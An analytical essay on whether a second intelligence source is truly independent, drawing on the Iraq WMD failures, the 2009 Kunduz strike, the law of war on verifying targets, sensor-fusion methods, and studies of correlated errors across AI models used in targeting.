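Most of these faults occurred together in the intelligence on Iraq. "Curveball" was the codename of an Iraqi chemical engineer who told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. That service refused to give the Americans direct access to him, but passed his account to Defense HUMINT, the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT distributed almost 100 reports from him.

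Three other people supplied one report each on the mobile factories, so the roughly one hundred documents about them came from four people. In a joint estimate in October 2002, the American agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and attributed the claim about the factories to several sources.

None of the four accounts proved reliable. Curveball claimed to have been present at an accident in 1998, but he was not in Iraq at the time, and the CIA withdrew his reports in 2004. The second source, an asylum seeker, took back his story in October 2003. The CIA and a foreign service had already judged the third source, introduced to the Americans by an exile group, to be a fabricator. The fourth described equipment on lorries and railway wagons, but after the war investigators found no evidence that Iraq had such systems.

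There is no public proof that the four sources copied one story, and the CIA's investigation found no evidence that the exile group or any other organisation had directed Curveball. People who wanted asylum, or an invasion, may each have offered the kind of story that Western governments already half believed. If so, their lies matched because they had the same audience. Tracing the reports to different people would not have been enough to show that their errors were independent.

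The collection channel was also a weakness. Curveball, the asylum seeker and the third source all reported through Defense HUMINT, whose officials considered it a mere "conduit" for Curveball's reports and left analysts to decide whether he was credible. The analysts could test whether his story was consistent and technically plausible, but a competent engineer could invent a story that passed both tests. Some CIA officers tried to check him and raised doubts, but the agency didn't change its position before the war.

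The third source's report then came back into circulation. Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but did not withdraw his earlier report or attach the warning to it. Analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that a report came from him, which was not always obvious from the text. By July his claim was in new intelligence papers, and in February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell used it in a speech to the United Nations. A target bank could fail in the same way if an informant still counted as a second source months after everyone had stopped trusting him.

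The supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq is a clearer example of a single origin. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about a deal, one of which claimed to contain the exact text of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002, an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome a set of documents about such a deal. The CIA later concluded that the documents were forgeries and that the earlier reports had been drawn from them. Before then, an analyst might have mistaken the documents for independent confirmation of the reports.

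The forger made careless mistakes, such as describing a meeting in one document as taking place on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The International Atomic Energy Agency recognised the forgeries as soon as it reviewed its copies, but the CIA took months to examine them. Checking the original documents would have shown both that the reports had a common origin and that the documents were fake.

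Circular reasoning continued after the invasion. American troops and their allies found two trailers, which the CIA described in May 2003 as probable mobile plants for biological weapons. When Curveball saw photographs of them, he identified components similar to those he had described. The trailers and his account thus seemed to confirm each other. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated Iraq's weapons after the war, concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to produce hydrogen.

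The assumption behind all this was that Iraq still had banned weapons and was hiding them. The WMD Commission considered this a reasonable starting point because Iraq had deceived inspectors before, but found that analysts had begun to fit the evidence to it. According to a CIA review, the pre-war analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998. A senior chemical weapons analyst said that he and his colleagues had begun to doubt that Iraq had much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons then made them more inclined to believe it did. The conclusions about chemical and biological weapons appeared to support each other, although both depended partly on Curveball.

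The assumption also led analysts to explain away contrary evidence. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile factories used. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone watching by satellite. A CIA memorandum described years of unsuccessful searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the factories were well hidden. Under Bayes' rule, finding a factory and failing to find one cannot both make its existence more likely. The search was not a second source if the analysts would have kept the same belief whatever the inspectors found.

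### How engineers avoid counting data twice

Engineers face a more exact version of this problem when they combine several sensors' estimates of an object's position. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that streams of measurements can be correlated if they share noise, if they use the same map or starting estimate, or if one already contains measurements from the other. Merging them as if they were independent understates the uncertainty of the combined estimate.

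Suppose one drone places a lorry 100 metres past a bridge and another places it at 110 metres, each with a typical error of 10 metres. If the errors are independent, the average of 105 metres has a typical error of about 7 metres. If both drones have exactly the same navigation error, the average still has a typical error of 10 metres, so treating the errors as independent would understate it. A network can understate the error much more by passing an estimate round and merging it with itself. Merging a hundred copies as if they were independent measurements would reduce the stated error from 10 metres to 1 metre without any new observation of the lorry.

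One remedy is provenance, the recorded chain from a conclusion back to its original sources, with dates and processing steps. If each estimate comes with a list of the measurements used in it, the receiving computer can leave out those it already has. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also recommends that, where possible, computers exchange only the difference between a new measurement and the predicted one, because these differences are closer to independent than whole estimates. Similarly, an intelligence agency could send only what its own informant added, instead of a summary that includes everyone else's reports.

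The WMD Commission found that in 2005 American intelligence had no electronic system for tracking which sources lay behind its finished papers and briefings. When a source turned out to be a liar, staff had no way to know which papers relied on him. Provenance records would have solved that problem, but they would not have revealed an assumption shared by several analysts unless someone had written it down.

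When no one knows how far two estimates overlap, engineers can use a method called covariance intersection. It uses the variance of each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. For a single quantity, such as distance along the road, the ordinary formula for independent estimates and the cautious one are:

independent: 1/*V* = 1/*V*₁ + 1/*V*₂

cautious: 1/*V* = *w*/*V*₁ + (1 − *w*)/*V*₂

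Here *V* is the variance of the merged estimate, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. The ordinary formula counts each estimate in full. The weights in the cautious formula add up to one, so the same information cannot count twice. Each drone's estimate has a variance of 100. The ordinary formula gives a merged variance of 50, a typical error of 7 metres, while the cautious one gives 100 whatever the weight, so the typical error stays at 10 metres. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) makes the same point with two estimates of equal variance, where the method reports no gain in precision if the correlation is unknown.

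*Split Covariance Intersection with Correlated Components for Distributed Estimation* (Cros, Amblard and colleagues, 2024) describes the purpose of such methods as guaranteeing that the merged estimate does not understate its error. The guarantee depends on each source reporting its own error accurately. If each drone reports an error of 10 metres but is really off by 50, covariance intersection will not correct it.

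The method can discard good evidence to maintain its guarantee. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method's results pessimistic because it treats all the data as completely correlated and cannot use any independent information they contain. Cros and colleagues propose a version that discards less of this evidence when engineers know that part of the error is common to all the estimates.

Being cautious about independence loses much less accuracy when the sensors have different strengths. For example, a radar might measure an object's distance to within 1 metre but its sideways position only to within 10, while a camera does the opposite. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives an error of about 1.4 metres in both directions, compared with about 1 metre if the two were known to be independent. This is a good reason to look for a second source that is accurate where the first is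 not.

For a yes-or-no claim such as the rockets in the warehouse, the rough equivalent is to assume that the second source may have copied the first and leave the probability at 32 per cent. A strict reviewer could insist on this until someone had traced the caller's story. The objection is that analysts can seldom prove that two people never spoke, so the army would pass up many valid targets. But tracing can be useful without producing certainty. If it showed, perhaps through a study of past files, that such callers copied only one time in ten, the probability would rise to 69 per cent.

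### Agreement about the wrong claim

Independence reduces error only if each source is informative about the same claim. A source that gives positive reports as often for invalid targets as for valid ones has a likelihood ratio of 1. Ten independent sources of this kind would leave the probability at 5 per cent. The satellite picture of the warehouse is such a source for the claim about the rockets.

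In December 2002 an aide to the CIA's deputy director drafted a memorandum that listed reasons to believe Curveball. American contractors had replicated the design he described, and it worked. That showed Iraq could have built a mobile factory, but an engineer could have drawn the same design even if Iraq had never built one. Technical intelligence had confirmed the existence or layout of facilities he described, including a Baghdad office building. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents about "mobile fermentation", which were more relevant but showed only interest in the idea. Only a second émigré, apparently the asylum seeker who later took back his story, had reported such a facility in use.

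A CIA officer who distrusted Curveball had raised this objection at a meeting the day before. She argued that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the place, not that he knew of any biological weapons work there.

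## Does the law require a second source?

No treaty sets the number of sources a commander needs before an attack. The closest provision is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. They must also take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

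The Protocol formally covers wars between states, and the United States never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) nevertheless treats the duty to verify as customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the Protocol and applies in civil wars too. According to *Insufficient Knowledge in Kunduz*, Marchant's study of how much a commander must know before an attack, the American government disputes the ICRC's methods but applies many of the Protocol's provisions as policy.

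### What counts as feasible

In its judgment on the Kunduz strike, the European Court of Human Rights said that many states limit "feasible" precautions to those that are practicable or practically possible in the circumstances of the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Rešlová reproduces the passage in *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, a casebook edition of the judgment.

Marchant collects more detailed readings. The Danish military manual mentions time, intelligence resources and the protection of one's own troops. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, would consider how long it would take to get more information, how much doubt it would remove, what else the surveillance aircraft is needed for, and the risk to its crew. William Boothby, a former lawyer in the Royal Air Force, adds that the commander should consider each way of verifying the target and decide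 whether it is feasible.

On these readings, the same words require very different amounts of checking. An army that builds a target bank in peacetime has months to find a second source and would struggle to justify not looking for one. A platoon under fire from a window can check little beyond what it sees there.

This is the main reason writers find no fixed number of sources in Article 57. Marchant states that the law prescribes neither the quantity nor the quality of intelligence. Michael Bothe, who co-wrote a commentary on the Protocol, drew a similar conclusion from its drafting. He argued that the negotiators could not regulate every variable of combat and left such details to rules of engagement and technical instructions, and a two-source rule is a detail of that kind.

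The law can require a second source in a particular case, even though it doesn't require one in every case. If a commander has a single report and a real doubt, and a drone could resolve the doubt in ten minutes without great risk, sending the drone is feasible and Article 57 requires it.

### Doubt and certainty

Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52, if attackers doubt whether a place normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is being used to help the enemy's military action, they must presume that it is not.

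Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the rule on persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and that the rule does not override the commander's duty to protect his troops. The Pentagon rejected a legal presumption of civilian status in the 2015 edition of its law of war manual. In a 2023 revision, it told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

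Scholars also disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Stefan Oeter, perhaps the strictest among those Marchant discusses, holds that commanders must use all the reconnaissance available to them until they are sufficiently certain that the target is military, and must hold back if doubt remains. Yoram Dinstein accepts that nobody can guarantee absolute certainty and requires due diligence and good faith. Jean-François Quéguiner treats verification as a duty to make an effort, so a commander who has doubts must seek more information but does not break the law merely by being wrong. A. P. V. Rogers, a former British army lawyer, would judge commanders by the situation as they saw it.

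These accounts give different results when a commander feels no doubt. If only his own state of mind matters, a credulous officer has less checking to do than a careful one, because his duty to look further never arises. Marchant avoids this result by considering the information available to a reasonable commander. The test is then whether such a commander would have had doubts, which is close to what people disagreed about over Kunduz.

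### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

On 3 September 2009, insurgents in northern Afghanistan hijacked two fuel tankers and killed one of the drivers. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from a German base of ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country. The insurgents enlisted people from nearby villages to drain off fuel so the tankers could move again. The times that follow come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Hanan v. Germany* (2021). Press accounts differ, sometimes by more than half an hour.

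At about 8 p.m. an informant told the base about the hijacking. At 9.55 p.m. an American bomber on another task received orders to look for the tankers, and it found them at about 12.15 a.m. Its video showed the tankers, several other vehicles and numerous people. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, followed events from the command centre with a captain and two sergeants. The captain repeatedly went to see an interpreter to question the informant. At about 12.30 a.m. the informant reported that armed insurgents were emptying the tankers and that no civilians were there. His description of the scene matched the video.

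The bomber ran low on fuel and left at 12.48 a.m. One of the sergeants asked ISAF headquarters for a replacement and learned he could have one only for "troops in contact", meaning that ISAF soldiers were facing the enemy. At about 1 a.m. Klein declared troops in contact, although none of his soldiers was facing the enemy.

Two American F-15s arrived at about 1.10 a.m. Their crews discussed with the command centre whether to use 2,000-pound or 500-pound bombs. The crews suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people around them, but Klein refused. He had someone ask the informant again whether civilians were present, and the informant repeated that there were only insurgents. At 1.49 a.m. the aircraft dropped two 500-pound bombs.

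The bombs killed two sons of Abdul Hanan, an Afghan villager. The boys were twelve and eight. Nobody has established how many others died. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the UN mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians. The German federal prosecutor thought about fifty people had been killed or injured in all. Germany later paid $5,000 each to the families of 91 dead and to eleven injured people, without admitting a legal duty to pay.

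### Did NATO forbid attacks on one source?

The first detailed account came from The Washington Post, whose reporter had travelled with NATO's fact-finding team. Chandrasekaran (2009), in *Sole Informant Guided Decision on Afghan Strike*, described a recent directive from General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of ISAF. It forbade troops to bomb residential buildings on the basis of a sole source, and required them to establish a "pattern of life" to make sure no civilians were in the target area. The directive did not cover air strikes in the open, such as one on a sandbank, but NATO officials told the reporter that McChrystal wanted the same standards for all uses of air power, except when troops were in imminent danger.

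Other outlets left out the qualification. VOA News' *Washington Post* (2009) described a ban on bombing "civilian targets" on a sole source. DW's *Kunduz reactions* (2009) reported that relying on a single source would violate NATO rules, and also that ISAF's spokesman denied anyone had breached them. A reader of all three reports might have thought that three news organisations had confirmed a general two-source rule, when two of them were repeating the first less accurately.

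Klein relied on the exception for imminent danger. He told the fact-finding team that he had declared an imminent threat, and feared that the insurgents would prepare the tankers for attacks on police stations or his own base. He testified to a parliamentary inquiry, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll* (2010), that insurgents had been stealing police vehicles and tankers. He also said that a tanker bomb had killed 39 people in the southern city of Kandahar in late August, and that an ambush had wounded three of his soldiers on the day of the hijacking.

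That is good evidence that a stolen tanker could be used as a bomb, but much weaker evidence that these two, which were stuck on a sandbank, were about to be. Die Linke, a left-wing party that opposed the German deployment, concluded from the inquiry that the tankers had been moving away from the base and that no intelligence had ever indicated a plan to attack it with them.

### Which claims had a second source

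Counts of the sources at Kunduz range from one to three. NATO's investigators counted one human source. Marchant lists three (the informant, the bomber and the F-15s), though elsewhere she argues that Klein had "two sources" for the absence of civilians. The counts differ because the sources supported different claims in the target file.

The tankers' location had excellent corroboration. The informant put them on the sandbank, and two kinds of aircraft found them there. Video also confirmed that many people were present. *NATO Probing Deadly Airstrike* (Chandrasekaran, 2009) cites a senior American defence official who said staff had counted 56 people on and around the vehicles in video taken just before the explosion, but that it was not clear whether they were insurgents.

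The bomber's crew partly corroborated that armed insurgents were among them by reporting small arms and rocket-propelled grenades. Nobody seriously disputes that Taliban fighters were at the scene. The later F-15 pictures showed people only as black dots and were too coarse to show weapons.

The claim that no civilians were present rested on the informant alone. The video added almost no support (in Bayesian terms, its likelihood ratio for the claim was close to 1), because a crowd of insurgents looks the same on a thermal image at night as a crowd of insurgents and villagers. According to the prosecutor, the Taliban's clothing did not distinguish them from civilians either. Seeing weapons could not show that civilians were absent, since armed men would appear in both kinds of crowd.

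"The whole story matched 100 percent," Klein told the investigators. The match suggested that the informant could see the sandbank or was in touch with someone who could. (Hanan's lawyers later alleged that the informant had not been there.) But an informant can correctly describe two tankers and a crowd and still be wrong about who is in the crowd. The CIA officer who distrusted Curveball had raised the same objection about the buildings Curveball described.

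The size of the crowd may even have been evidence against Klein. Hanan's lawyers argued that Taliban fighters normally moved in groups of ten or fewer, which would make several dozen people around two tankers look more like villagers collecting free fuel. The Düsseldorf court found that the lawyers had not supported this argument with suitable evidence, and the prosecutor found that the numbers gave Klein no reason to doubt his assumption.

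The time of the strike is equally ambiguous as evidence. The prosecutor reasoned that civilians seemed unlikely to be present at 1.49 a.m. during Ramadan, at least 850 metres from the nearest village. Hanan's lawyers replied that many civilians had been outside that night because it was Ramadan, when Muslims fast by day. An Afghan official asked the fact-finding team who goes out for fuel at two in the morning, but a ten-year-old boy in hospital in Kunduz had ridden to the site on a donkey because everyone was going.

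The command centre apparently also knew about one civilian, the surviving tanker driver. In the cockpit transcript cited by Marchant, the pilots asked about the driver and were told that "he's willing to sacrifice that". One driver would probably not have made the attack disproportionate, but his presence meant that the informant was already wrong about one person when he said everyone there was an insurgent, unless he wasn't counting the driver.

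### Why asking again added little

Klein had the informant called at least seven times. The prosecutor counted this in Klein's favour, and it does suggest that he cared about the answer. But if the informant had already made up his mind, his later answers added no evidence to his first. With the likelihood ratio of 9 from the earlier example, his seven answers together would multiply the odds by only 9, while seven independent reports would multiply them by nearly five million.

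Calling the informant repeatedly was a reasonable way to check whether his report was still current, but a very poor way to check whether it had been right originally. If he could not tell villagers from fighters in the dark at 12.30, he could not do so at 1.30 either. If he wanted the tankers bombed for reasons of his own, he would have lied each time. The calls could catch a change, such as new people arriving, only if he noticed and reported it.

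All the answers also came through the same interpreter. According to one account that Marchant cites, the interpreter said the people were "all involved", and "insurgents" was a misleading rendering. "Involved" could also describe a villager with a jerrycan, so if that account is correct, the informant may have answered truthfully all seven times.

Repetition still seems to have affected the decision. In a 2011 statement on the inquiry, the Social Democrats' parliamentary group (SPD-Fraktion) noted that Klein had first rejected a proposal for the bomber to attack at once. He approved a strike more than an hour later, although the group said the tactical picture had not changed. This is an opposition party's reading, but it fits the court's timeline, in which the main new information after the bomber left came from coarser pictures and more calls to the informant.

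The pilots nearly provided an independent check. One told the other that "something doesn't feel right but I can't put my thumb on it", and they repeatedly asked to fly low over the tankers. But the controller on the ground had spoken of an imminent threat, and one pilot reasoned that the controller might have more information. The controller was relying on the pilots' own video and the informant. Each side could therefore take the other's confidence as a sign of knowledge that neither had. The false declaration of troops in contact made this worse because it implied that soldiers were close enough to see what was happening.

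Marchant compares Kunduz with an air strike near Djakovica, Kosovo, in April 1999. NATO pilots attacking a convoy grew uneasy because it did not look like the military convoys they knew. They decided themselves to pause their strikes until they knew more, and a slower A-10 aircraft took a closer look. Its crew reported civilian vehicles among the military ones, and the attacks ended. The aircraft had already struck the convoy by then, so this is hardly a model of verification, but the second look was at least capable of giving a different answer from the first.

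### What else Klein could have done

Whether Klein did everything feasible depends on what he could have obtained before the tankers moved. Marchant argues that he should at least have asked for a surveillance aircraft with better cameras. The crew of one such aircraft radioed about twenty minutes after the bombs fell and offered to see whether they could help. The F-15s had also encountered an A-10 on their way. German special forces were stationed at Kunduz, though their part in the events remains largely classified.

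She also says Klein had seven hours in which he could have sought information, but the court's timeline does not support this. The bombs fell less than six hours after the informant's first tip, and only 94 minutes after the bomber found the tankers. Even so, the tankers were stuck, two armed aircraft were watching them, and requesting another aircraft would have taken one radio call. The prosecutor concluded that no further reconnaissance had been possible in time, but the public record does not show that anybody asked for it.

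The low pass is a harder case. It would have endangered nobody on the ground and given villagers a chance to flee. Klein had used low passes with flares in his first days in command, when he withheld live weapons because nobody had clearly identified the enemy. But the fighters could have fled too, and the strike was meant to kill them as well as destroy the fuel. The prosecutor accepted this as a reason to give no warning.

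In his defence, Klein testified to the German Bundestag that a commander never has a complete picture and must at some point decide without one. That is true of nearly every attack, but it justifies acting on incomplete evidence only when waiting is dangerous. His defence therefore depends on the imminent threat, which was the least well supported part of his case.

### What each inquiry decided

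Five bodies reached conclusions that people often cite against one another, although each had a different question before it.

| Body | Question | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| NATO's inquiry, October 2009 | Did the strike follow ISAF's procedures? | One human source was inadequate for so complex a target area, according to leaked extracts |
| German federal prosecutor, April 2010 | Had Klein or his sergeant committed a crime? | No. Klein expected no civilian deaths, and the strike was lawful |
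| Parliamentary inquiry, October 2011 | Did the strike comply with the German mandate, orders and rules of engagement? | Klein broke some of the rules, and should not have ordered the strike |
| Federal Court of Justice, October 2016 | Could relatives claim compensation from Germany? | No. Klein could not have foreseen the presence of civilians |
| European Court of Human Rights, February 2021 | Had Germany investigated the deaths effectively? | Yes |

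NATO's report remains classified. The magazine Der Spiegel published the remark about the single source, and Marchant warns that a few sentences from a long report may mislead. The leaked passages also mention actions "inconsistent with ISAF procedures and directives", so the investigators apparently judged Klein by the command's own standards. The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, a legal organisation in Berlin, has claimed that the ICRC found the attack unlawful in a confidential report, but outsiders cannot check that.

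The prosecutor found no war crime because the offense required Klein to expect excessive civilian harm with certainty, and he had expected none. That finding did not settle how much verification the law requires. But the prosecutor also had to consider murder under ordinary criminal law, and he found the strike lawful because the informant had proved reliable a few days earlier, the informant's account matched the video, and the law did not require absolute certainty. Any breach of ISAF's rules was irrelevant because those rules were stricter than the law.

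NATO and the prosecutor could therefore both be right, because a commander can break his own side's rule on sources and still meet the legal minimum. So a two-source rule may have no force outside the chain of command, since under German law, as the prosecutor applied it, breaking the rule did not make the attack a crime or even unlawful.

Other conclusions do conflict. The Federal Court of Justice held that the presence of civilians had not been objectively foreseeable and that Klein had taken all feasible precautions. But the UN mission in Afghanistan had concluded that it "should have been apparent" that many civilians were near the tankers. Both were judging what a reasonable observer would have realised about the same crowd.

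The European Court of Human Rights did not decide whether the strike was lawful, because Hanan complained only that Germany's investigation had been inadequate. The judges found that the prosecutor had established the facts reliably, including how Klein had verified the target. They criticised Klein's involvement in interviews and visits in the two days after the strike, because his own responsibility was under investigation, but did not think it had made the investigation inadequate. The court therefore did not approve attacks based on a single source in *Hanan*.

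### Does AI policy add a duty?

The main Western policies on military AI do not require a second source either. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, sets no minimum number of sources. Its 2023 version requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic testing and, for some systems, senior review. It uses "verification" to mean checking that a system works as intended, not checking a target. The directive covers weapon systems, so software that merges intelligence and gives an analyst a list of buildings is at best on the edge of its scope.

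NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability, and explainability and traceability. Britain's 2022 principles include human responsibility and require the relevant people to understand AI systems and their outputs. Traceability would help an analyst find out whether two inputs share an origin. But neither set of principles requires the analyst to check, or to reject the target if the inputs do share one.

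The longest-running UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a group of government experts had until 2026 to draw up elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. These talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. They would not have covered the Kunduz strike, nor would they cover an AI system that only recommends a target to an officer. The General Assembly has taken up military AI more broadly, including decision-support software.

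Human Rights Watch has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty that would ban fully autonomous weapons. A corroboration duty would allow these weapons but regulate the evidence behind each attack, so a state could support either measure without the other.

States that oppose new binding rules, including the United States and Russia, have long argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. They have a point about verification, because Article 57 and its customary equivalent apply whether a lead comes from an informant or from software. But existing law did not settle whether one informant reporting by telephone was enough, and a NATO inquiry and a German prosecutor disagreed about it. States that want a definite number of sources will have to write it into their own rules of engagement or agree on it with others.

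## Can an AI system's output count as a second source?

An AI system's output can count as a second source only if it rests on information that the target file does not already contain. Whether it does depends on the software's job. A detector looks for objects in new sensor data, such as a launcher in that morning's satellite image. A scoring or merging system combines intelligence that the army already holds. A reviewer checks a finished target file for mistakes. Reports from all three on the same target might look equally authoritative on a screen.

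| Software | Its report on the warehouse | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Long crates in the yard, in a new drone picture | The new picture, which is a source for the crates |
| Scoring system | 87 per cent likely to be a weapons store | Nothing, if the score comes from the informant's report and the old picture |
| Reviewer | No contradictions in the file | A second reading of the same evidence, unless the software also searched data outside the file |

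### Detectors

The source behind a detector is the sensor, and the software only interprets what the sensor recorded. The Washington Post describes an Israeli algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. If the algorithm finds the fabric at a place that an informant has also named, the photograph counts as a second source. The algorithm might mistake a farmer's tarpaulin for the fabric, but that error would be unrelated to any reason the informant might have to lie. The analyst should still count the photograph and the algorithm together as one source.

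Face recognition is a detector, and it is easy to read too much into its results. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) explains that the software converts a face into a mathematical description, compares it with the faces in a database, and returns a probability rather than a yes or no. A lower threshold for a match finds more of the people in the database but also produces more false matches. Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. If the software wrongly matched two different faces once in 10,000 comparisons, searching 30,000 faces for a man who was not in the database would produce three false matches on average. Even a correct match shows only who a man is. The evidence that he is a fighter comes from the record attached to his face, which may be the same record that made him a suspect.

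A detector also adds nothing if its answer does not depend on the picture. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images in words. In its examples, three separately trained models made the same confident mistake without using the relevant visual evidence. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how common this is. But if an analyst tells such a model that an armed group uses the warehouse and then asks what the building is, the answer "weapons store" may come from the analyst's statement rather than the image.

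### Scores and merged findings

The IDF's public statement on Habsora and Lavender, last updated in October 2026, describes tools that combine what is already there. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence on people. According to the statement, both tools rely on sources that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. Neither produces anything that an analyst could not have found without it, and neither can be the sole basis for a target. So by the army's own account, their output is not a separate origin of information. (The wording does leave room for a search that finds something in photographs that analysts could have opened but never did. The photograph would then be the new source.)

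An intercept cannot corroborate a score that was computed from it. Three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scored each person on the likelihood that he belonged to an armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas files could raise the score. If an intercept showing a man in such a WhatsApp group raises his score, an analyst who then records that intercept as confirmation of the score has counted the same evidence twice.

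Anyone who has read and understood the intercept already knows everything the score could take from it. Given the intercept, the score is equally likely whether or not the man is a militant, so its likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1. With the figures used earlier, the intercept raises the probability that he is a militant from 5 to 32 per cent, and the score leaves it there. An analyst who treated the score as a second independent report would arrive at 81 per cent.

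The score can still be informative if it draws on something the analyst hasn't read, such as a captured membership list. The list is then the second source, and the analyst should open it and cite it. The software itself adds only a general pattern, for instance that militants often change phones or addresses. This is a background assumption applied to everyone in the database, and it may fit other people equally well, such as a family that has fled its home twice.

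### How merging hides the origin of a finding

Analysts can avoid double counting only if they can see what went into a result, and merging sources tends to remove that information. The Israeli military and intelligence services built a shared store of intelligence, "the pool", partly because units had failed to share what they knew during the 2006 war in Lebanon. Hundreds of algorithms analyzed the data, and their estimates fed into Habsora. Two algorithms could therefore agree about a building because both had processed the same intercept. An analyst who sees only their conclusions can't distinguish this from agreement between an intercept and a photograph.

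The problem became worse further up the chain, where reports to senior Israeli commanders left out whether a finding came from people or from software. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told The Washington Post, adding that even the person who prepared the report may not have known the difference. The omission mattered because, according to two people, an audit had found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer.

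These recollections come from unnamed former officials, and some of the paper's sources opposed the unit's turn towards AI. The IDF insists that analysts examine the sources behind every Habsora suggestion. Both accounts can be true, since the analysts had access to those sources and the commanders saw only a summary. A record of the sources behind a merged finding would have to reach the person who approves the attack. Otherwise, a commander who asks for two sources may get one intercept and a score derived from that same intercept.

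### Do two models make independent mistakes?

An army could buy a second model from another company and treat agreement between the two as corroboration. Software engineers have tried something similar with N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

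Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

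Six of the programs made no errors, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The students had found the same things difficult. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Programs from different universities shared faults too. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to prevent such faults.

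*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. Among the 48 programs that passed the trial cases, two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Majority voting still cut failures by about two thirds, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. A second model can therefore be worth having even when its errors are not independent, but an army that assumed independence would greatly overestimate the benefit.

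Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 per cent.

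Two models can agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict simply because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models to estimate how strongly each question attracted a particular mistake. The 38 models they studied still agreed on wrong answers more often than those estimates predicted. This excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most as for the most similar pairs, so choosing a dissimilar checker reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

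Choosing a more accurate model as the second source does not make its errors independent of the first model's. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded the answers of others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A model that reviews target files could likewise approve a bad file if it would have made the same error.

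In a specialist field, majority voting can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

Intelligence work involves more uncertainty than an exam, so forecasting is perhaps a closer comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The 0.77 probably exaggerates the models' dependence, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research,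 so they may not be directly comparable.

Asking the same model again is the weakest check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) had models follow coloured paths through a picture and list the eight colours in order. When two runs of one model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Rerunning a model resembles Klein's repeated calls to his informant at Kunduz. Repetition can expose a random slip, but the model will usually repeat a mistake that comes from how it reads the picture.

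A second AI agent built on the same model is a weak second source if it takes over the first one's work. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reports a set-up in which one agent failed 39 per cent of its missions and the other failed 37 per cent. Both failed on 36 per cent of missions, compared with about 15 per cent if their failures had been independent. Some of those joint failures may have come from bad work that the first agent handed over. But even when two agents used models from different companies and worked separately, the odds that one failed were about 18 times higher if the other had failed.

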